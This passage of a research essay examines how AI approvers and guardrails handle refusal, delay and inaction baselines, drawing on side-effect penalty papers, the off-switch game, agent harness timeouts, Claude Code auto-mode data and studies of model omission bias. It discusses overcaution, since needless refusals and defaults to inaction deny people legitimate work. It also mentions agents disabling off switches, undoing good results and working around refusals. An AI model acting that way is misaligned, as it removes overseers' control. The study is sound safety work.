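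The paper states that it considers only existing people and that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it presents surgery as the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without repeating the restriction to existing people, so readers can easily mistake a result based on one moral view for general advice.

### The assumed medical benefits

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, not an estimate from evidence. It requires treatments that stop ageing, work for nearly everyone and reach people worldwide. The model also assigns zero probability to a safe launch that fails to deliver these treatments.

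If a safe launch has a 10% chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40, the average is 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, the average is about 54 years and the highest acceptable risk is 25%. Because the possible benefit is so large, even someone sceptical about life extension might accept a substantial risk under this model, unless they also discount the distant future.

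Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Trials and distribution could also slow treatments invented by superintelligence, but in his models the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. If approval and distribution took ten years, launching a year earlier would not save anyone who would die in the ten years after that launch.

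Several commenters objected that ordinary medical research or more limited AI might greatly extend people's lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer delay, but said that progress against ageing had been slow so far. In the paper, he considers a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. Research that slows ageing would therefore save lives directly and make waiting for safer AI less harmful.

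## Why doing nothing is a poor baseline for AI plans

Estimating what people lose when an approver refuses an AI's plan requires predicting what will happen without the plan. AI safety researchers developed methods for a similar comparison in the late 2010s, but their aim was to stop an AI from doing needless damage while it carried out a task. They measured how much the AI's actions changed the world, usually compared with what would happen if it did nothing. Many newer designs still treat doing nothing as harmless.

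### Scoring an action by its side effects

A robot told to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase because nobody thought to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

score = task reward − β × (difference between the actual world and a baseline).

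β sets how heavily side effects count. If walking around the vase takes a few extra seconds, the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

There are several ways to measure the difference. Krakovna and colleagues' "relative reachability" is the average loss in the AI's ability to bring about each possible state of the world. If there are ten possible states, the baseline leaves all ten within reach and breaking the vase rules out two, the penalty is 0.2. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose "attainable utility preservation", which measures how well the AI could still pursue a set of other goals. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how much of goal *i* the AI could achieve after action *a*,

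penalty = sum over all goals of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|.

The other goals don't need to be sensible. In small simulated worlds, five random ones were enough to make the AI careful.

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, of which the last two are versions of the inaction baseline.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The world when the AI started | The AI may block changes made by other people |
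| **Never having acted** | The world now if the AI had done nothing since it started | The AI may undo its own good results |
| **Not taking the latest action** | The world if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action | The AI may miss delayed effects |

The starting state is a poor baseline when anything else in the world is changing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An AI that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it.

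Attainable utility preservation uses the third baseline, which gives inaction a penalty of zero. If *a* is "nothing", every term in the sum is *Q*ᵢ(nothing) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing) = 0. Turner and colleagues present this as an advantage. An idle AI still misses the task reward, so the score includes that loss, but not the other harms that follow. A robot told to fetch coffee gets no penalty for ignoring a fire it didn't start. If it puts the fire out, the formula counts that as a large side effect, because many goals the fire would have ruined remain achievable.

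*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that any bad outcomes of doing nothing "don't count as side effects of the agent's actions" because the agent did not cause them. That is a reasonable way to decide what to blame an AI for. But an approver has to choose between two futures, and preventable harm makes one of them worse regardless of who caused it.

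The measures also leave out some of the people affected. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that these methods protect the AI's own options. If a patient loses the chance of treatment because the AI did nothing, the AI may still have all of its own options.

### A car on a bend

Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a bend. Suppose the car will leave the road and crash unless the AI steers now, and each of ten other goals is worth 1 if the car stays on the road and 0.1 if it crashes. Steering raises their total value from 1 to 10. Turner and colleagues divide the change of 9 by the total after doing nothing, which is 1, and multiply by a weight of 0.67, so the penalty for steering is about 6. Doing nothing has no penalty. In most of their experiments, the reward for completing the task was only 1, so an AI with these settings would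 let the car crash.

Turner and colleagues' formula penalises steering away from the crash because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. They had a good reason to count gains, since an AI that hides from its off switch also gains ability. Relative reachability can be set to count only losses. Steering then has no penalty, but the AI can be careless. Krakovna and colleagues note that it could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

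Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that "never having acted" is no safer as a baseline if the AI takes over a moving car from a human driver. They consider finding safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the objection to any task that is harmful to interrupt. For example, an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave half the records in each system.

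### Undoing good results

In another test, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the AI earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the AI, so an AI penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 in each of 15 later steps, leaving the vase safe earns 35 in total, while putting it back on the belt earns up to 50. With most versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the AI learned to put the vase back, which they call "offsetting".

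Comparing each action only with not taking it removes the incentive to offset, because the AI incurs the penalty once, when it earns the reward. But offsetting is sometimes useful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an AI opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the AI closes the door behind it. The AI incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the AI has no reason to close the door.

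Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the baseline of "never having acted" and suggested rewarding the AI for as long as the task's result lasts, so that it would keep the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, and that an AI that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on that change.

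### Effects that arrive later

If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it reaches the ground, it will break no matter what the AI does next, so we never count the damage if we only compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

Turner and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which an AI will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seems to make little difference. With their experimental settings, the penalty for disabling it now is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with shutdown. The version of their AI that did not simulate the future failed this test.

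The remedy is to simulate two futures, one that begins with the action and one that begins with doing nothing, and compare them at a later point. Turner and colleagues assume that the AI does nothing further in either simulation. Lindner and colleagues point out that the AI then can't account for the follow-up actions that would make its first action safe. On the bend, the simulated AI would steer once and then let go of the wheel, so both futures could end in a crash and steering would seem pointless. The simulation also has to run long enough, because harm that occurs after it ends isn't counted.

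### The value of switching off

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The outcomes are as follows, where *U* is the value to the person of the robot's proposed action.

| Robot's choice | Person would switch it off | Person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | *U* | *U* |
| **Propose the action and wait** | 0 | *U* |
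| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 |

A robot that is unsure whether *U* is positive does best to wait, because a rational person will stop only harmful actions.

Scoring "off" as zero is harmless as long as *U* measures how much better the action is than switching off, not the action's value in isolation. Suppose a car will scrape a barrier if it continues, a loss of 10, but crash if it switches off, a loss of 100. *U* is then +90, so the car should continue. If the scrape were scored as −10 and switching off as 0, the car would switch off and crash.

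The table also puts no penalty on waiting, since an approved action is worth *U* whether the robot acts at once or asks first. Newer models relax both assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives being off an expected value that need not be zero. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original to tasks with many steps and treats a choice between permission and shutdown as a special case. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), shutting down a good proposal counts as a loss, and asking and overseeing also lower the payoff, so a badly chosen rule for when to ask can be worse than letting the AI go ahead.

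### Guardrails with a fixed limit

A guardrail is a check that blocks an AI's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail in which an AI that only makes predictions estimates the chance that another AI's action would cause harm. With a limit of 5%, this guardrail would block the security update described earlier, which had a 10% chance of damaging a company's database. It would not take into account the 30% chance of a theft without the update.

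Doing nothing is an even worse baseline when a system overestimates the harm from actions as a precaution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports experiments in which some guardrails tended to overestimate the chance of harm. This error is safe only if nobody suffers when the guardrail blocks an action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an AI's prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. If damage and theft both count as harm, the security update lowers the log-odds from −0.85 to −2.20, so the guardrail would allow it.

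Log-odds can still mislead an approver. An action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to ten in a million increases the log-odds by 2.3, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% increases them by only 0.44. A limit of 1 on the increase would block the first action and allow the second. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that the limit needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky, and that an AI that acts needs a cautious default.

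### Safe fallbacks

A fallback is an action that designers consider safe enough to replace a rejected one. A car's fallback might be to slow down and pull over. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design fallbacks, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. A fallback also has to suit the situation, since stopping is safe in a car park but not on a level crossing.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to current AI agents. Several weaker AI models score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and for a fallback, such as deferring or doing nothing. After each action, the system adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty:

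new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the average loss that users will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. A large enough λ makes the AI choose the fallback every time.

Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback never causes a loss. If it does, the rule can leave the AI stuck choosing the fallback. Suppose that in 30% of cases the fallback causes a loss of 1, and users tolerate such a loss in 5% of cases. λ then keeps rising on average even when the AI always chooses the fallback, so the fallback's own harm leads the AI to keep choosing it.

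A test of the method used 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote three solutions, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. The fallback was the least thorough solution.

| Rule | Problems solved | Solutions used that contained the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Always use the fallback** | 12.0% | 0% |
| **Tolerate flaws in 5% of cases** | 14.3% | 5.0% |
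| **Tolerate flaws in 25% of cases** | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| **No oversight** | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The safety score doesn't penalize unsolved problems, so always using the fallback gets a perfect score while leaving 88% of the problems unsolved. That may still be the best policy here. Without oversight, the agent solves 51 more problems but introduces 165 flaws, so removing oversight is worthwhile only if solving a problem is worth more than three times the harm of a flaw. The comparison could change if the unsolved problems were serious security holes.

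Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text-based games that have no option to do nothing. The fallback was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss. This is a better rule when every option does some harm, but someone must estimate each option's harm.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each action its own fallback, which keeps the intention but commits the user to as little as possible. The agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. A contract fixes these fallbacks in advance so that an operator cannot choose whichever one makes an action look least risky.

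In Chen's system, the charge for an action is its estimated risk minus the risk of its fallback, based on a simulation of both futures or on past records. The comparison can include the harm of holding back, such as a late fee on an invoice. But the charge cannot fall below zero, so an agent gets no credit for reducing risk. If it has a risk budget of 10 and prevents an expected loss of 50, it still cannot take an action with a charge of 11. This stops an agent from offsetting dangerous actions with beneficial ones, but it also means the budget does not measure the agent's overall effect on risk. A fallback that preserves the agent's intention can also lose the benefit of acting. For example, a warning about a contaminated medicine protects nobody while it remains a draft.

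### Forecasting the world without the plan

Approvers can also compare a plan with a forecast of what will happen without it, including what people will do instead. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses such a forecast to define harm. Its "baseline value" is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the AI, and an AI that does worse than this is detrimental.

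The baseline forecast includes changes that will happen without the AI. In one example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the world as it is and 3.7 from improvements people will make on their own. An approver who assumed the world would stay the same would credit the AI with those improvements. If the world were getting worse, the same mistake would hide the harm of refusing the AI's plan.

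For a plan with many steps, Naiff and Goel discuss comparing the whole course of action with inaction over the same period. This takes later steps into account, such as the landing after a jump. But the AI may still undo good results within the period, and the comparison leaves out effects that come after the period ends.

Chaos also complicates forecasts. A small action may eventually change the weather, so any two simulated futures will differ in countless ways unrelated to the plan's merits. Lindner and colleagues warn that an AI penalised heavily for such differences may refuse to act at all, while one penalised lightly may do real damage. They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but believed nobody had put this idea into practice by 2021.

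An AI that is rewarded when its plans are approved can gain by exaggerating how badly things will go without them. This is another reason to separate forecasting from planning and to check past forecasts against events, although once a plan goes ahead, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

### Always deferring to a person

Marklund and colleagues also describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, which compares an AI with one that always delegates to a human. This avoids treating inaction as safe, because a person who takes over a car can steer it. But it requires an estimate of how well the person would do, and some people would do badly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

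They also model an adult who sometimes makes mistakes, especially when little is at stake. Suppose an action is worth either 1 or −1, switching off is worth 0, and the person judges correctly 73% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the action is good, acting at once is worth 2*p* − 1 on average and deferring to the person is worth *p* − 0.27. Deferring is therefore the best choice only when *p* is between 27% and 73%. Above that range, the person would block so many good actions that acting at once would be better, provided the AI's estimate of *p* is reliable.

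This calculation assumes that the person answers at once. If nobody answers in time, as when a car leaves the road while its passenger is asleep, the outcome depends on the default the designers chose.

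## How today's AI approvers handle refusal and delay

Every system that asks for approval has a timeout default, even if nobody chose it. A program with no rule for unanswered requests waits. If an action has to happen tonight, waiting until morning has the same effect as refusing it.

### When nobody answers

A harness is the software that carries out a language model's actions and determines which ones need a person's approval. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes building one and testing ten others by hand. The tests showed how five of the ten handle an unanswered request, and four of those five wait indefinitely. Joshi relied on notes and memory and did not record the versions, so the count is only a rough guide.

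The possible rules limit different losses and ignore others.

| If nobody answers, the system... | Loss it limits | Loss it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits without limit** | A late "yes" still counts | Everything people lose in the meantime, including other work stuck behind the request |
| **Waits and sends one reminder** | The same, and the wait may be shorter | The same, if nobody sees the reminder |
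| **Refuses after a set time** | The agent can move on to something else | The benefit of an action that someone would have approved a minute later |
| **Refuses at once when nobody is there** | The agent loses no time waiting | The benefit of every action that the absent person would have approved |

In the earlier example, an update would close a security hole in a company's database tonight, and refusing it leaves an expected loss of 60 from theft. If the approver is asleep, the hole stays open all night under all four rules, so the expected loss is 60 under each.

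The four rules differ in how they affect the rest of the work. Suppose an agent starts a six-hour job at 11 pm and asks for permission at 11:10. If it waits and someone answers at 8 am, it finishes at 1:50 pm instead of 5 am. An agent that treats silence as a refusal could finish everything except the step it asked about before 5 am. That is better only if the rest of the job is useful without that step, and none of the four rules checks this.

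Joshi recommends deciding separately for each piece of work whether a person is watching. If nobody is, the harness should immediately refuse anything that needs permission and tell the agent why. People who schedule overnight jobs then have to write rules in advance for whatever the agent may do alone. This lets them decide while they are awake, but only about actions they can foresee.

An agent needs to know why a request was refused to judge whether to ask again. An agent that learns nobody was there can repeat the request in the morning, while one that receives only "denied" may drop the task or look for a way around the refusal. Joshi lists cases where information like this is lost. A harness that shuts down with a request still open may record it as cancelled, which the agent then mistakes for a person's refusal. A screen may also show "Nothing running" while an agent waits for permission,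 so the person causing the delay doesn't know.

Some designs for business software make deferral a separate decision. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a checkpoint that can allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer it. The checkpoint defers actions that it cannot confidently judge. The system has to track deferred actions and preserve their order, so that none disappears silently.

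As an example of an action to defer, Errico describes an agent that starts replacing passwords and keys outside the usual maintenance hours. Errico argues that deferral keeps the system safe until more information arrives, which is true if the agent has made a mistake. But a company would also replace its keys at an odd hour if somebody had just stolen them, and deferral would then give the thief more time to use them. Unusual timing is a reason for suspicion, but it is also common in emergencies, so an approver that always defers unusual actions will delay many urgent ones.

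Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a production system with 85 tools for tasks such as creating maintenance tickets. When an action looks too risky, the system suspends it, saves a copy of its details and asks someone to approve it. The action goes ahead only if that person approves, so not replying has the same effect as refusing. Pan and Hou argue that no valid task can stall permanently, because every unfinished stage in their protocol has a next step. But the pause for approval is not one of those stages, and a task can still stall if nobody takes the next step. The saved copy ensures that the approval applies to the action the agent proposed, but that action may no longer make sense by the time it is approved.

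Records can hide this kind of delay. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a rule produces a decision and can attach obligations to it, such as getting a person's approval. An organisation that counted only the decisions would record a "yes" for an agent still waiting for approval.

### How people answer Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users reject 3% of these requests and 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

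Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than single actions. Part of it may be arithmetic. A plan contains many actions, and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. If people objected to 3% of actions, independently of each other, they would find something to object to in

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans with 16 actions.

Rejecting a plan also tends to do less harm than stopping work halfway, because the agent hasn't started and the user can say what to change and get a new version within minutes. Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans came back revised, so the 39% includes an unknown number of plans that people only postponed.

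A 97% approval rate would be fine if people read the requests and nearly all were harmless. To test whether people notice a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

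The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake would have done them little harm, so people may be more careful with their own code. The software made fewer false approvals than the testers did, but Anthropic gives no figures from this study for how often either rejected harmless commands.

Frequent requests also drive people to avoid the approval system. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. AIDS patients similarly bypassed the FDA by smuggling drugs when they stopped accepting its judgement. In both cases, an approver that delays too many good actions also loses the chance to stop bad ones.

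In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic reviewer, "auto mode", the default for most individual and team customers. The company reports that users at businesses that adopted it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted to a project).

If the reviewer caused the whole difference, approving actions by hand had been reducing these users' output by a fifth (1 ÷ 1.25 = 80%). A fifth of an eight-hour day is 96 minutes, or about one minute per request for someone who gets 100 requests a day. That is plausible if the agent often stops while the user is doing something else.

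But Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison. Enthusiastic programmers may be more likely to try a new feature, and may also submit more code with or without it. The number of pull requests also doesn't show how valuable they are. The 25% is therefore weak evidence of how much is lost through delay, though it is one of the few published figures at all relevant to the question.

### How false blocks add up

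According to Anthropic's earlier engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by company employees.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, told to lean towards blocking, checks each action, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two stages together block 0.4%. The rate for a whole plan is higher because each action checked is another chance for a mistake. If a harmless plan has *n* actions that need checking, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996ⁿ.

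| Checked actions in the plan | Chance of a false block with both stages | Chance with the fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4% | 59% |
| **50** | 18% | 99% |
| **100** | 33% | Over 99% |
| **200** | 55% | Over 99% |

Many steps, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, need no check, so a plan with 50 checked actions may have many more than 50 steps.

False blocks are probably not independent. A plan that uses an unfamiliar server may run into the same objection repeatedly, while most plans never do. Plans with 50 checked actions would average 0.2 false blocks each whether or not the blocks were independent, but if the blocks came in groups of four, only 5% of these plans would have any.

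Those plans would fare worse, however, because Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If mistaken blocks were independent, three in a row would happen in only about three of every million harmless plans with 50 checked actions.

A single false block rarely ends a plan. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts the loss as one retry. If the agent is running without a user, repeated blocks end the program because there is nobody to ask, and the rest of an overnight job is left undone.

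Anthropic's August report does not update the 0.4% figure, although the company has since changed the reviewer. It says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a block since mid-May. The report calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure can't show that because it doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

### The missing price of a false block

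The slower check reduces false refusals but allows more false approvals. Anthropic tested both stages on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these actions, and the two stages together missed 17%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the slower check prevents about 8,100 false blocks and lets about 10 more dangerous actions through. It therefore prevents roughly 780 false blocks for each extra false approval, and is worthwhile unless a false approval does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block.

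If a false block wastes 30 seconds, avoiding 780 of them saves six and a half hours. That would justify letting through one more action that takes an hour to repair, but not one that takes a day. If false blocks sometimes end overnight jobs, the slower check is worth much more. Anthropic doesn't estimate the losses on either side in either report, and the 17% comes from so few cases that the true ratio could be quite different.

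Counting every false block as one retry also treats all harmless actions as equally useful. Blocking a command that tidies up old files does almost no harm, but blocking one that cancels a mistaken payment before a midnight deadline could lose the whole payment, even if the agent finds another way by 12:05 a.m.

The automatic reviewer would have trouble recognising the difference because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it found that adding the missing material made the reviewer worse at catching agents that overstep.

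But withholding command results from the reviewer also removes most of the evidence about the harm a refusal would cause. If the agent runs a command and discovers that a disk will be full in ten minutes, the reviewer doesn't see that result. Unless the user mentioned the deadline, the reviewer has to judge the action as if it could wait.

Anthropic says the right comparison depends on what people would do without the reviewer. It considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for those who examine every action carefully. What people would otherwise do is a more useful baseline than an agent that does nothing, but Anthropic applies it only to the harm from approvals.

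### Language models that prefer inaction

An approver built from a language model may also have its own bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. Dolan (2025) describes these studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

The first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group. There the models were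 more generous than people and often favoured actions such as donating money, so their preference for inaction in the dilemmas was not a general reluctance to recommend action.

The second study reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The published version reports 474 new participants, while the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490. The models again preferred inaction, and they also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was the exception. Rewording changed people's answers much less.

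The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, such as choosing between a partner and friends. The models showed both biases again, but the human participants did not. This makes it less likely that the unusual situations in the earlier dilemmas caused the results.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version Meta had trained to be a helpful chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version before that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur also had extra training, so the cause is probably something specific to chatbot training. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. The evidence comes from one family of models, so other companies'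 training may have different effects.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

One weakness of these tests is that a model's answer depends on details unrelated to its judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier moral tests and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models and found that they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of neutral letters, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

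A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may favour the word "no", whichever option comes last, or rejecting whatever the question asks about. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible causes in 1.35 million trials of ten more recent models on 20 dilemmas. Huang varied the question, the order of the answers and their labels independently, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to +1.

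Without extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the ordinary test, meaning it said "no" almost regardless of the question. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of that score and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejection. An approver that seems overcautious may therefore simply favor a particular word, which its designers can correct by changing the answer format.

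By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna without extra reasoning scored close to zero on the ordinary test but leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42 when the labels were neutral. Such a model would tend to approve a plan if asked whether it approves, and to object if asked whether it objects. More reasoning reduced this lean to 0.22. In Sonnet 4.5, reasoning removed most of the lean towards "no".

Both effects were largest when a model showed no strong preference in the dilemma and almost disappeared when it did. Changing the wording is therefore unlikely to make a model approve an obviously terrible plan, but it can change the decision on a borderline one.

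The wording of the question also determines which mistake a bias causes. A model biased towards answering "no" will refuse too much if asked "May this action go ahead?" and approve too much if asked "Should this action be blocked?" Anthropic's fast filter uses the second form, in which "yes" means block, so a bias towards "no" would make it approve too much. But the filter is also instructed to lean towards blocking, and its 8.5% rate of false blocks suggests that this instruction has the stronger effect.

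Huang also tried having the models answer in free text, with other models recording which option each answer chose. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. The results also matched the models' ratings of each option well. This method adds a step, but it keeps a plan's approval from depending on whether "yes" or "no" comes first.

### Omission bias in newer models

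Huang's results explain much of the "no" bias, but they don't show whether models are biased toward inaction itself. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A driver who wants the deer put down should speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. A model that recommends silence in both is favoring inaction, because silence leads to a different outcome for the deer in each.

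Among the eight models in the main test, the share of pairs with inaction both times ranged from 6% to 55%. It was lower for the larger model in each of three families. In Llama 3.1, for example, it fell from 49% to 11%. Additional tests covered some newer models:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.6** | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
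| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

Grok 4.3 was almost as inconsistent as GLM-4.6 but leaned slightly towards action, so a model can score low for omission bias and still be affected by the default. Lee and colleagues did not test the strongest models now available.

These figures overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which schools of ethics disagree. In a random sample from the wider collection, the average for the eight original models was 17% rather than 30%.

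The measurement is also flawed because inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that favours the word itself appears to favour inaction. Some of Sonnet 4.5's 17.9% may come from the habit that Huang found. A bias towards "yes" could likewise hide real omission bias. The second study by Cheung and colleagues separated the two effects, so it is better evidence that omission bias exists, but it used older models.

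For an approver, omission bias means leaving the default in place. An approver with this bias refuses to start a database repair, but also refuses to cancel the same repair once someone has scheduled it. The timeout default, which determines what happens if the approver doesn't answer, may therefore also influence its answer, so a badly chosen default can do harm even when the approver responds in time.

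Lee and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would help. The results are averages for the eight original models.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer directly** | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| **Think step by step** | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| **State a moral principle first** | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
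| **Answer, then argue the opposite** | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| **Answer, then imagine the default reversed** | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, but reconsidering a first answer made it worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model whose first answer is inaction then generates reasons for it. Even the best instruction replaced some unnecessary inaction with unnecessary action, and some models did worse. When the smaller Llama 3.1 had to state a principle first, its rate of inaction rose from 49% to 90%. Designers therefore need to test an instruction on the model they plan to use.

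None of these experiments tested models that approve plans for AI agents. An approver that sees forecasts and costs may behave differently from a model advising on a dilemma. But many plans that reach an approver are close calls, and Huang found that the wording of a question mattered most in such cases.

### Guidance against needless refusal

Developers know that their models can refuse too much. In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic states that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". Many approval systems give doing nothing a score of zero, which is inconsistent with this principle. However, the principle does not specify how much would be lost by refusing a particular request, and a model still needs that information to decide well.

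OpenAI reorganised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, so a needless refusal violates the most basic value. But a list of values doesn't specify how much a day's delay matters compared with a small risk of harm, so an approver has to judge that itself.

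*OR-Bench*, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, tests models for needless refusals. It contains 80,000 prompts that look unsafe but are not, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. It also has 600 harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testing both kinds of prompt shows the trade-off between false refusals and false approvals.

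Such a benchmark counts every refusal equally, so refusing to explain a plot twist in a crime novel lowers the score as much as refusing to explain the symptoms of an overdose to a worried parent. The model also answers each prompt straight away, so the score doesn't measure delay. A model that scores well could still leave an urgent request waiting all night when used to approve plans.

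## How an AI plan approver can count "no" and "later"

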